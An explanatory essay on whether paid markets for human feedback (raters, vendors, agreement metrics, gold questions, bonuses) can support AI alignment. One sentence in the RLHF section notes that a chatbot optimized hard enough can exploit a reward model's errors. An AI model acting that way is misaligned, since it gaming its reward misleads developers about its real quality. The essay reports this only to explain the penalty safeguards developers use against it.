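# Can Markets for Crowdsourced Human Feedback Support AI Alignment?

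## What is human feedback, and how is it bought and sold?

In artificial intelligence, human feedback means people's judgments of a model's answers, which developers use to train or test the model. A person might pick the better of two chatbot replies, flag a reply as dangerous, or grade a legal memo that a model drafted. Anyone who does this is a rater, whether a crowd worker, a contractor, a volunteer or a doctor paid by the hour. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind buy much of this work from outside companies.

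Buying human feedback matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in keeping with human goals and values. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Coyne (2026) explains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a model at that stage tends to reproduce the patterns in the text, including harmful and biased speech. Qualities such as tact and honesty about doubt are easier to recognise than to define in rules, so developers pay people to judge answers many thousands of times and train the model on the results. If those people are careless, dishonest or all alike, the training carries those problems into the model.

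### From a choice to a trained model

The basic unit of human feedback is the preference comparison, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to many chatbots. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, replied with just a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that a recent source is worth checking. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which was also the correct one. The comparison records only that choice, so it doesn't show whether the rater cared about the fact, the caveat or simply the length.

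A pile of such choices cannot by itself score a new answer, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. It is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that puts out a single number, the score. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

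Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the formula predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 also give 73%. A reward model built this way can rank two answers, but its scores have no natural zero, so a high score does not show that an answer is good in absolute terms.

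Training applies the formula in reverse, adjusting the scores to make the raters' known choices as likely as possible. Less expected choices change the scores more. With A at 73%, a rater who picks B moves the scores 2.7 times as much as a rater who picks A (0.73 against 0.27), whether the rater noticed a real flaw in A or clicked without reading, because the formula has no term for carelessness. If a fifth of the raters in this example flipped coins, the share choosing A would fall from 73% to about 68%, and the fitted gap between the answers' scores would shrink from 1.0 to roughly 0.78. Honest disagreement among careful raters could shrink the gap by the same amount.

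The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This step gives the method its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A known weakness is that the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, so a chatbot trained hard enough to score well can end up exploiting the reward model's errors. Liu and colleagues describe the usual safeguard, a penalty that grows as the chatbot's answers move away from those of the model it started as. The penalty limits how much a bad reward model can distort the chatbot's answers, but it doesn't fix the reward model. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, the best known, skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. These methods still need comparisons, so little changes for the people who sell them.

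### What else raters make

Comparisons caught on partly because choosing between two answers is much easier, and therefore cheaper, than writing an ideal one. Yet by 2026 a good deal of the money was going to the harder work. Josh Dzieza (2026), reporting for The Verge and *New York Magazine*, interviewed more than 30 people in the industry. Some write demonstrations, which are ideal answers for a model to imitate, also known as golden outputs. Others write out every step they took to reach such an answer, in the style of a chatbot's internal reasoning. Others look for requests that make the model fail, known as stumpers. Many write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. On one project for the vendor Mercor, hundreds of people each wrote a prompt, an ideal response and a detailed checklist, and a single task took several hours. On another, teams of bankers or lawyers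 role-played a fictional company and produced a hundred or more documents, which a second team then used to stump a model.

According to Dzieza, AI companies turned to rubrics because they lacked automatic tests for many tasks. Models could improve at programming by trial and error because a computer can run code and check whether it works. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so they have collectively paid professionals billions of dollars to write rubrics. Other raters can then grade any number of answers with a rubric, or another model can (this is called AI feedback). Because the human judgment is in the criteria, a criterion that a lawyer leaves out affects every grade given with that rubric, whereas a rater's mistake in a comparison affects only that comparison.

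Vendors also sell safety work. In the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for its September 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it engages workers through outside platforms to select preferred answers, evaluate safety, and do adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. This work produces oversight data, meaning human judgments that steer or check a model's behaviour. By contrast, a problem about an inventory dashboard, written to stump the model, mostly makes the model better at dashboards. The same companies sell both kinds of data, often using the same workers, so a rise in a vendor's sales is weak evidence that labs are buying more oversight.

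### One order, from lab to rater and back

If a lab wants several thousand comparisons of medical answers, someone has to decide who should rate the answers, what instructions to give the raters, how to check the results and how to combine ratings when raters disagree. Coyne finds that developers make these decisions very differently and often explain them only partly or not at all.

The lab briefs a vendor, a company that recruits and manages raters and sells their work. The vendor adds its own instructions through training materials and team leaders. These instructions can be very specific. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked spreadsheet for workers at the vendor Surge AI who wrote prompts and answers for Anthropic's Claude. It listed more than 120 sites they could use, including Harvard and the Mayo Clinic, and more than 50 to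 avoid, including *The New York Times* and Reddit. Because raters had to follow this list, their choice of sources was not a free expression of their own opinions about which ones deserve trust.

Contracts show that buyers have more bargaining power than vendors. One example is Anysphere's *Inbound Master Services Agreement*, the standard vendor contract of the company behind the coding tool Cursor. It covers all kinds of vendors, so labs may well buy ratings on other terms, but it gives a fair idea of the form. A separate statement of work sets the task, schedule and fee. Anysphere has thirty days to accept or reject the work. It must explain a rejection in writing, and can then demand a free correction or refuse to pay. It owns everything the vendor produces on the job. The vendor may not use AI without approval, neither side may publicise the deal without the other's consent, and Anysphere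 can end the deal on fifteen days' notice.

Raters do the work set out in the brief, and other raters usually review it. One contributor to Longreads recalls waiting in line on a 24-hour video call to discuss a task with a reviewer. The data then go to the lab, which can run its own checks before training on them. The lab's money reaches the raters through companies such as Mercor, which passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors, according to Zhidongxi (2026), a Chinese technology outlet summarising a report by The Information.

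Almost nobody in this supply chain can see the rest of it. Raters know the buyer only as "the client" and the project only by a codename. Dzieza found workers so afraid of breaching confidentiality that they disguised even the codenames, writing "Poe" for a project called "Raven". The trade union CWA describes long chains of subcontractors, and gives the example of a man who rates Google search results but works for a different company, Telus. Outsiders can see even less. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on disclosure, records that Anthropic uses internal teams and a variety of outside vendors. It gives the company no credit for disclosing the vendors' names, its instructions to them or raters' pay, though it does acknowledge the standards Anthropic sets for workers' wellbeing.

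Labs have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, since their rating instructions reveal what they are trying to build. But secrecy also hurts the quality of the feedback. A rater who is unsure what the developer meant cannot ask the developer, and a developer who suspects that some raters rushed must rely on the vendor's records to check. The arrangement also gives raters little reason to commit to a project. The Longreads contributor was hired for seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, and was dropped from each without warning. Mercor replied that it gives as much notice as it can, which may often be true if its clients hold termination rights like Anysphere's.

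### Who sells it

Sellers differ mainly in whom they let in and how they pay.

| Kind of supplier | How people get in | How pay usually works | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd platform | Open registration, with little prior selection | A small sum per task | Amazon Mechanical Turk, Clickworker |
| Research panel | The panel keeps members' age, country and other traits on file, and buyers order a sample by them | A fee per study | Prolific |
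| Managed vendor | The vendor recruits, trains and supervises | Per task or per hour | Surge AI, Invisible Technologies |
| Expert network | Screening of professionals by CV and interview | Per hour, at professional rates | Mercor |
| In-house staff | The developer hires people itself | A wage or salary | Teams at xAI and Meta |

Academics still rely on the platforms in the top two rows. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language processing. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 53% had used Prolific and 47% Mechanical Turk. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), based on interviews with 52 people who post tasks on open platforms, argues that buyers have the most influence on those platforms because both the platforms and the workers depend on them for income.

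The large labs have moved from choosing raters themselves to hiring companies that choose them. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic hired mainly experienced American workers on Mechanical Turk for a 2022 study, and later others through the freelance site Upwork. It selected the most prolific workers and did not filter anyone by how often they agreed with others. By the time of Claude 3, in 2024, Anthropic was leaving the hiring and management to "data work platforms", and its 2026 system card uses much the same phrase.

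Expert networks screen workers most strictly. Applicants to Mercor sit an on-camera interview with an AI named Melvin, and those who get an offer pass a background check and install monitoring software. Bloomberg Government's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that Mercor and its rivals pay some professionals hundreds of dollars an hour. The advertised size of these networks may overstate how many people work on them. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), puts its network at more than five million experts. Eight months earlier, the company's own figure in Dzieza's article was around 30,000 people at work each week. Even with fast growth in between, most of the five million are probably registered but not working.

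In-house work looks like a normal job by comparison. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* profiles four reporters who took up AI work. The two who trained models for xAI and Meta earned more than they had in journalism. A third, who did piecework for Invisible Technologies, usually earned less than she did from reporting and found the competition for tasks exhausting. Four people are too few to establish a pay gap, but the difference is what one would expect when some workers earn a wage and others compete for tasks.

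"Expert networks" sometimes supply crowd work, so buying from one does not guarantee expertise. Dzieza describes a Mercor project for Meta that was effectively crowd work, with some 5,000 people tagging Instagram videos for $21 an hour.

### What an independent infrastructure would have to do

"Independent" here means that no single AI developer owns the seller, and "infrastructure" means a service that many developers rely on. Both words fit the trade at least loosely. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) places data providers such as Scale AI and Mercor upstream of the model developers, along with chipmakers and cloud companies. Foody describes Mercor's business as infrastructure, and Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that the company places experts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A shared supplier saves each lab from building its own workforce,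 but one vendor's bad screening can affect several labs' models at once.

The market for human feedback differs from the market for cloud computing in two ways. First, servers are largely interchangeable, but a lab orders feedback to its own specification and may not know until long afterwards whether it got what it ordered. Second, a cloud company has many customers, while Dzieza counts only about half a dozen AI companies that buy this data in bulk. Even an independently owned seller can depend on two or three clients to stay in business.

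For alignment to rest on such a market, four things would have to be true:

1. Buyers can verify quality, well enough to tell careful judgments from careless or fake ones before training on them.
2. Enough work is available at a bearable price, including in fields where few people are competent to judge.
3. Sellers survive, so that a lab does not lose its raters, and their experience, each time a contract ends.
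4. The raters are varied enough that the model does not absorb the outlook of one narrow group.

Whether sellers survive is a question about businesses, while the other questions are mostly about the feedback they sell. If buyers cannot tell good feedback from bad, they will pay for both, and a vendor can grow rich selling feedback that does little to improve a model.

Quality and variety can also conflict, depending on what raters are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or hold some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public with a say in how the system behaves. The usual quality checks suit only some of these roles. Gold questions, which are tasks with known answers mixed in with ordinary ones, test whether a rater agrees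 with the designers. The agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer, is a sensible measure when there is a right answer. When the aim is to learn what a divided public thinks, disagreement is part of the finding, so a vendor that drops raters for disagreeing with the others will make its data worse even as its reported quality improves.

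## Can a buyer tell good feedback from bad?

A buyer can fairly cheaply catch raters who click at random. Telling a careful rater from a half-careful one is much harder, because there is no correct answer to check a preference against. If one rater picks the warmer of two replies to a worried parent and another picks the more informative one, one of them may have been skimming, or both may have read every word and want different things from a chatbot.

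Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when the same people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues barely correlated. Other raters form a view on the spot, so the order or wording of the question can change it. Some also interpret the question differently, so "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They worry about judgments on matters such as harm and political neutrality, which are more important for alignment.

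This is less of a problem with rubrics. Yunzhong He, who works on training and evaluation at Scale AI, told the podcast Silicon Valley 101 in October 2026 that RLHF mostly taught models people's tastes, for which there is no standard answer. He said tasks graded by rubric have right answers, even if everyone words them differently.

### What agreement rates measure

Buyers who have no answer key compare raters' choices with each other or with the buyers' own. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) hired people to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. On the set the researchers had studied most, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the raters could hardly have done better on this measure. Researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80%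 of the easiest, and on about 95% of those they had discussed together.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors provided the feedback after passing a test of how well they spotted harmful answers and how sensitive they were to different groups' preferences. They agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who took no test, agreed 77.3% of the time. If a vendor had advertised these agreement rates, the untested group would have looked better.

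*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reports a lower figure. Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers agreed about 63% of the time, which the paper calls poor. Anthropic had chosen those workers for the quality of their conversations with the model, because it expected good writers to be good judges.

Recent agreement rates vary even more. Raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs in *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where people chose the more persuasive of two arguments, they agreed only 56% of the time. That figure covers only people who passed both of the study's attention checks, so inattention is unlikely to explain it.

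These percentages aren't comparable until one allows for luck. Two people flipping coins agree on half of all two-way choices but only a quarter of four-way ones. The standard correction is:

chance-corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means no better than luck, and 1 means perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa applies this idea to two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha extends it to any number of raters, even when some have skipped items. Correcting for luck can change how two projects compare. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), raters picked the best of four texts. The project's researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann et al., 2023). That is lower than the 73% for the Reddit summaries, but the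 corrected scores are nearly equal, at 0.47 and 0.46.

| Study | Who agreed with whom | Options | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with raters | 4 | 38–44%, depending on the task | 0.17–0.25 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with raters | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Tested raters with each other | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
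| Ouyang and colleagues | Untested raters with each other | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowd workers | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |
| *TaP* | Raters with each other | 2 | Nearly 80% | About 0.6 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Attentive raters with each other | 2 | 56% | 0.12 |

The last column assumes that guesses would split evenly between the options. When one answer is far more common than the other, raters agree by chance much more often. Two raters who each flag a random 5% of answers as dangerous, without reading any, would agree 90.5% of the time, almost always on "safe". A pair with 92% raw agreement on that task would score only 0.16. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) had people classify how research papers describe their raters, and ran into this problem. Overall agreement was 79.2%, but several categories combined high raw agreement with a low alpha. The problem is especially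 likely in safety work, since dangerous answers are usually rare.

Raters can get a high corrected score and still be wrong, because the formula corrects for agreement by chance but not for shared mistakes. If two lazy raters always choose the longer answer, they agree every time and score a perfect 1. Similar people make similar mistakes, and so do similar models. The AI judges in *TaP* agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for humans, which could mean that they judge better or that they share the same biases.

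A low agreement score is ambiguous too. The vendor's workers may be at fault, or the lab may need to rewrite its instructions. *Safe RLHF* (2023) found that crowd workers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall verdict, but 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when asked about each separately. Experts also agree on some questions much more than others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rating emotional support reached a kappa of 0.80 on whether a reply soothed the user but only 0.40 on whether it endorsed the user's view.

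Still, some low scores do reflect poor work. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 research papers. Crowd workers' agreement with a panel of human coders had an average alpha of 0.199. Language models averaged 0.329 and agreed with the panel more than the crowd did in 11 of the 14 papers. Since both groups labeled the same texts, task difficulty alone can't explain the crowd's lower score.

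### Voting and weighting

A buyer can get more reliable labels by giving each item to several raters and taking the majority answer. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, the majority answer of three raters matched the researchers 77% of the time, against 72% for a single rater. Using three raters triples the price of a label, and the team usually bought one label per comparison so that it could afford more comparisons. About 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which is enough to compare raters but leaves most labels unchecked.

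A plain vote also counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a remedy in 1979, and it remains the classic method. It works like this:

1. Take the majority answer on each item as a provisional truth.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates from it, separately for each kind of error (calling a dangerous answer safe, say, or a safe one dangerous).
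3. Work out the most probable answer to each item again, now giving more weight to raters with fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers settle.

On a two-way question, a rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, while one who is right 60% of the time gets about 0.4. One strong rater therefore outvotes five weak ones who all give the opposite answer. The method's great attraction is that the buyer doesn't need any questions whose answers are already known.

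But the method needs many overlapping labels, raters who make their mistakes independently, and a true answer for each item. Preference questions often have no true answer. If a fifth of the raters come from a community that finds a certain joke offensive, the method will treat them as error-prone and discount their votes on everything else. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier findings that even simple majority voting can under-represent social groups.

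Developers do have a reason to dislike contradictory data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, found that when pairs reflecting opposite preferences were mixed, the models tended to rely on irrelevant cues such as formatting. Specifying in advance which preference each pair should reflect gave better results, and it removes the contradiction without excluding anyone.

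It also isn't clear that removing raters helps. When Stiennon and colleagues dropped raters with low agreement from the training data, their reward model did not improve. Judgments that raters had marked as less confident were less useful than confident ones, but still useful. The result on agreement suggests that it is a poor guide to whose work is worth buying once raters meet a basic standard. A buyer may still need to remove the worst raters, as the team had already done.

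### Gold questions

Gold questions get around the missing answer key by using items whose answers seem beyond dispute. Scale AI, working for Ziegler and colleagues, collected items on which several trusted raters agreed, and it sometimes checked raters against the researchers' own answers. *HREF* (2024), which evaluates how well models follow instructions, recruited degree-holders on Prolific with approval ratings above 99%, then required each to get at least nine of ten easy pairs right.

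A short test can screen out most people who click at random, but it also rejects some good raters. Suppose a test has ten two-way questions and a pass mark of eight. Of the 1,024 equally likely ways to answer at random, 56 score eight or more, so a random clicker passes 5.5% of the time. A good rater who is right 85% of the time passes 82% of the time, so the test rejects 18% of good raters. If 1,000 people apply and 100 of them are clickers, five or six clickers pass, while about 162 good raters fail and make up most of the rejects.

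A longer test fixes this. With 40 questions and a pass mark of 28, fewer than 1% of clickers pass and fewer than 1% of good raters fail. The buyer then pays for four times as many answers it already knows and has to keep writing new questions, because raters share the old ones.

Half-hearted work is a bigger problem. If a rater who is right 85% of the time when paying attention does so for only half the items and guesses the rest, they will be right about 67.5% of the time and pass the ten-question test about a third of the time. Easier questions fail fewer good raters, but they test little beyond whether someone is paying attention. A rater can judge ten obvious pairs correctly and still have terrible judgment on close ones, which is where a lab most needs help.

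The answer key can also be wrong. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry, notes that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and that a check of 138 items found real faults in 59.4% of them. These problems had automatic tests, so one would expect their answers to be more reliable than those in a preference comparison.

### Expert review against self-consistency

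Buyers can instead have an expert re-judge a sample of each rater's work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out how large the sample must be and compares expert review with a cheaper check, in which the rater judges some items twice.

In their model, a rater pays attention to a share η of the items and flips a coin on the rest. An attentive rater's choice follows the spread of opinion in the population: if 60% of people prefer answer A, an attentive rater picks A with probability 0.6. The buyer wants to know whether η is acceptable (say 100%) or too low (say 80%). The chance that the rater agrees with an expert comes out as:

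P(agree with expert) = ½ + ½ × c × η

Here c measures how clear-cut the items are. For a single item it equals 4 × (p − ½) × (q − ½), where p is the probability that an attentive rater prefers A and q is the same probability for the expert. On a close call, with both probabilities at 0.6, c is 0.04. A fully attentive rater then agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and one who is attentive 80% of the time agrees 51.6% of the time. That difference is too small to detect in a reasonable sample. On a clear item, with both probabilities at 0.95, the two raters agree with the expert 90.5% and 82.4% of the time, which makes them much easier to tell apart.

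To see which case is typical, Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated how divided opinion was on each pair in four public datasets. For PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, they used existing reward models and adjusted the predictions to match the recorded choices. For HelpSteer they used human scores, and for UltraFeedback they used scores from GPT-4. On every dataset except Skywork, where most pairs have a clear winner, an expert would have to check roughly 100 to 500 items per rater to bring the errors down to a reasonable level. This figure is optimistic because it assumes the expert knows exactly how divided opinion is. If a rater does 1,000 comparisons a week, the expert has to redo a few hundred each week, so the lab might as well hire the expert to do the rating.

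For the self-consistency check, the formula is:

P(same answer twice) = ½ + ½ × (1 − δ) × η

Attentive raters sometimes change their minds, so the formula includes δ, the probability that an attentive rater's second answer is a fresh guess. The formula does not depend on how divided the public is. With δ at 2%, a fully attentive rater repeats 99% of their answers, and one who is attentive 80% of the time repeats about 89%. Over 50 repeated items, the first rater has 0.5 mismatches on average and the second has 5.4. In simulations with 10,000 trials per setting, self-consistency beat even the optimistic limit for expert review over a wide range of sample sizes. Its advantage was greatest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where opinion is most divided.

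The weak point is δ, because the paper assumes its value and nobody in the study judged anything twice. If δ varies between people, the check can't separate indecision from carelessness. A rater who repeats 90% of their answers could be fully attentive with a δ of 20%, or could have a δ of 2% and be ignoring nearly a fifth of the items. The model also assumes that careless raters answer at random. Real ones can use shortcuts, and anyone who always picks the longer answer will pass with a perfect score. That risk is greater if pay depends on the result. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a rater who consistently misreads "helpful" will also pass.

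Filtering out inconsistent raters can also change the results. In tests on two public datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters and found that the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any raters would flip some verdicts, since smaller groups give noisier majorities, but the researchers also found that the inconsistent raters leaned in one direction. So a vendor that applies such a filter partly decides what counts as harmful, and the buyer may never learn that the filter was used.

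My reading would be that self-consistency is a good cheap screen for coin-flippers and a poor test of judgment.

### A market for lemons

When buyers can't see quality, bad products can drive good ones out of the market. The economist George Akerlof showed this in 1970 using second-hand cars, the bad ones being "lemons". Suppose that a careful batch of ratings is worth $50 to a lab and costs $35 to supply, while a careless batch is worth $10 and costs $8. A lab that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value. If 70% of batches are good, that is $38, and careful sellers make up to $3 a batch. If 60% are good, it is $34, and careful sellers lose at least $1 a batch and leave. Once the share of good batches falls below 62.5%, the average value no longer covers the $35 cost of a careful batch. Only careless batches then remain, and the price falls to $10 or less, even though every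 careful batch would have created $15 of value.

Careful sellers have a strong incentive to cut corners well before the tipping point. At a price of $38, a careless seller makes $30 a batch, while a careful one makes $3.

Even a crude check can make this market work. Suppose half the batches for sale are good, which would normally drive careful sellers out, but the lab pays only sellers who pass the ten-question gold test. If careless sellers click at random, about 94% of the work that passes is good, and the lab can pay up to $47.50 for it. At that price, a careful seller, who passes 82% of the time, can expect about $39 per batch, which is enough to stay. A seller who clicks at random can expect less than $3, which doesn't cover the $8 cost.

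If half-attentive raters replace the clickers, and their work has the same value and cost, they pass about 32% of the time. Only 72% of what passes is then good, so the price drops below $39. A careful seller can expect about $32 per batch, which is no longer enough to keep careful sellers in the market. Under these assumptions, the market's survival depends on whether buyers can detect half-attentive work, which is the kind gold questions are worst at catching.

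Akerlof's traders meet once, though, while labs and vendors do repeat business. A vendor caught cheating loses future orders and may have few other customers. Zhidongxi reports that about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build AI models. But when margins are thin, losing future orders is less of a deterrent. At $38 a batch, a careful seller earns $3 on each honest batch and saves $27 by supplying a careless one, so it would have to sell nine more honest batches to match the gain from cheating once. If the client can leave on fifteen days' notice, the vendor may not expect to sell that many.

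Labs can also order a small trial batch before a large one, but sellers know which batch is the trial. Z Finance (2026), a Chinese trade outlet, describes an order worth 5 million yuan that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price per item was 1.5 to 3 yuan. The first 5% of the work was careful and the rest was padding. One trade-press story can't establish how common this is, but a simple defence is to sample at random from the whole delivery without announcing when.

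Reputation helps less than in most industries, because a vendor bound to secrecy can't point to its past work and has to advertise in other ways. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page presents tests of how well AI models do professional work, which the company built with its own experts in fields such as law and banking. The tests are decent evidence that Mercor can find capable people when its name is on the product, but much weaker evidence about an ordinary batch for a private client. Yunzhong He told Silicon Valley 101 that full-time staff do better work, while crowds are more flexible but make each person's quality hard to guarantee.

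Labs can test the data after buying it, which is the strongest answer to Akerlof. In an ablation, a lab trains a model with and without one vendor's data and compares the results. Z Finance reports that Chinese buyers now run this test on each vendor and permanently drop those whose data don't help. Huxiu also describes model companies blacklisting suppliers after ablations. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that a lab can't learn much about any one rater from the trained model, because the lab mixes many people's work together. But it can still learn something about a vendor that supplied thousands of items, which is enough to punish the vendor and give it a reason to police its raters.

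How well a lab can tell good feedback from bad depends on what it is buying. For programming data, the lab can count how many problems the model solves, although sellers can game even that measure. According to Z Finance, some data companies sell packages that closely match well-known benchmarks, which raise the model's score whether or not they make it more useful.

Oversight data often has no countable outcome to check it against. A lab that buys judgments about tact or harm has to evaluate the trained model with more human judgments, often from the same kind of people. Ouyang and colleagues tried a version of this test by splitting their raters into five groups, training reward models on four groups at a time, and checking the predictions against the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by new raters,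 so they had learned more than the quirks of particular people. But all the raters had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, and a bias they shared would have raised both numbers.

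## Does paying more, or paying differently, buy better judgments?

Higher pay mostly gets raters to do more work. Pay improves the quality of the work when extra effort would make a difference and the buyer can check, at least roughly, whether the rater made that effort. Most of the evidence comes from small jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where experimenters could count the mistakes. Labs can seldom count mistakes in preference comparisons, so much of the later research is about how to pay for care that the buyer can't observe.

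### What the crowdwork experiments found

In 2009 Mason and Watts varied the pay in two experiments on Mechanical Turk. Workers on higher pay did more work, but not better work. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, the habit of judging a value by the first figure one sees, because the better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more and so weren't motivated by the extra money. But a quota system, which pays for finishing a whole set of items, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate, which pays for each item.

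Later studies of bonuses had conflicting results, and Ho, Suri and colleagues tried to explain why in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015). In their first experiment, 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers proofread an article into which the researchers had inserted 20 typos. The base payment was $0.50. One group also got a $1 bonus regardless of performance, another got it only if they found 75% of the typos that other workers found, and a control group got no bonus. Workers offered either bonus found an average of 1.3 more typos than the control group. Total pay averaged $0.97 per worker with the conditional bonus and $1.50 with the unconditional one.

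Ho and colleagues think an unconditional dollar made workers read more carefully because they feared having their work rejected. A client on Mechanical Turk can refuse to pay for bad work, and each refusal lowers the worker's approval rating. To test this explanation, the researchers promised half the workers their base payment if they found at least one typo. Among workers who weren't offered a bonus, those given this promise found 1.5 fewer typos than those without it. So ordinary pay on the platform already works a little like performance pay, and workers with more money at stake have more reason to be careful. The researchers suggest that earlier experiments missed the effect because their tasks were easy or their instructions told workers how much was enough.

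The size of the bonus also mattered. A $0.05 bonus had almost no effect, but across the range tested, each extra dollar was associated with about 1.4 more typos found. The target mattered less, with similar gains whether workers had to find 25% or 75% of the typos that others found. A target of 100% produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up.

These results explain two earlier disappointing results. Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen had offered performance bonuses of only $0.03 on a base payment of $0.30. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013) found that the size of a bonus made no difference, but its smallest bonus was four times the base payment, and every group was offered one. Workers in that study did work harder and better when the bonus rose between two similar tasks, and worse when it fell. A vendor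 that cuts its bonuses halfway through a project may therefore get worse data than if it had paid the lower bonus from the start.

Ho and colleagues then tried a $1 performance bonus on other kinds of work:

| Task | Workers | Did people who took longer do better? | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding typos | 1,000 | Yes, by 0.42 typos per minute | 1.3 more typos found |
| Spotting differences between images | 800 invited | Yes, by 0.17 correct pairs per minute | Better than every other payment scheme tried |
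| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | No | No significant effect |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | 400 | No | No significant effect |

The handwriting workers had little room to improve, since they got 95.2% of words right without a bonus. Accuracy on the speech task was only 75.4%, yet none of the three bonus targets raised it, presumably because a bonus doesn't help a person make out an accent. Ho and colleagues call a task "effort-responsive" if trying harder improves the result. Before offering bonuses, they recommend running a cheap pilot that pays a few people a flat rate, to see whether the slower ones do better. The pilot can mislead, since slow workers may simply be more conscientious.

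None of these tasks was a preference comparison, and bonuses would probably help with some comparisons and not others. Spotting an invented citation in a long answer is a lot like proofreading, so a bonus should help. It should help less when raters choose between two accurate replies that differ in warmth, because a rater who has read both properly gains little from rereading them. Bonuses should therefore probably improve fact-checking and rubric grading more than judgments of taste. A lab could test this with the same kind of pilot, but it would need a way to score quality, which it lacks for contested questions.

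The finding about rejection probably carries over more easily, because it depends on whether raters believe someone will look at their work, and that belief can matter in any kind of task. It also suggests that guaranteed hourly pay makes raters less careful unless the vendor replaces the fear of rejection with another reason to be careful, such as the prospect of being invited back.

### Paying for effort that nobody can see

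Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal (a lab or vendor) wants careful work, the agent (the rater) bears the cost of taking care, and the principal sees only the result of an imperfect check. Ho and colleagues describe the rater's side of it roughly like this:

rater's expected gain = base pay × chance of acceptance + bonus × chance of earning it − cost of effort

The rater guesses both chances and chooses the level of effort that makes the total largest. A bonus therefore motivates effort only to the extent that the rater thinks effort raises the chance of earning it.

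A careful rater passes the ten-question gold test from the previous section 82% of the time, and a half-attentive one passes 32% of the time. If a rater would need $5 to make up for the extra time and tedium of attending to a whole batch instead of half, the bonus for passing has to be at least $10, because full attention raises the chance of passing by 50 percentage points. With 40 gold questions and a pass mark of 32, the two raters pass about 86% and 6% of the time, so a bonus of $6.25 is enough. A buyer can therefore spend money on better checks or on bigger bonuses.

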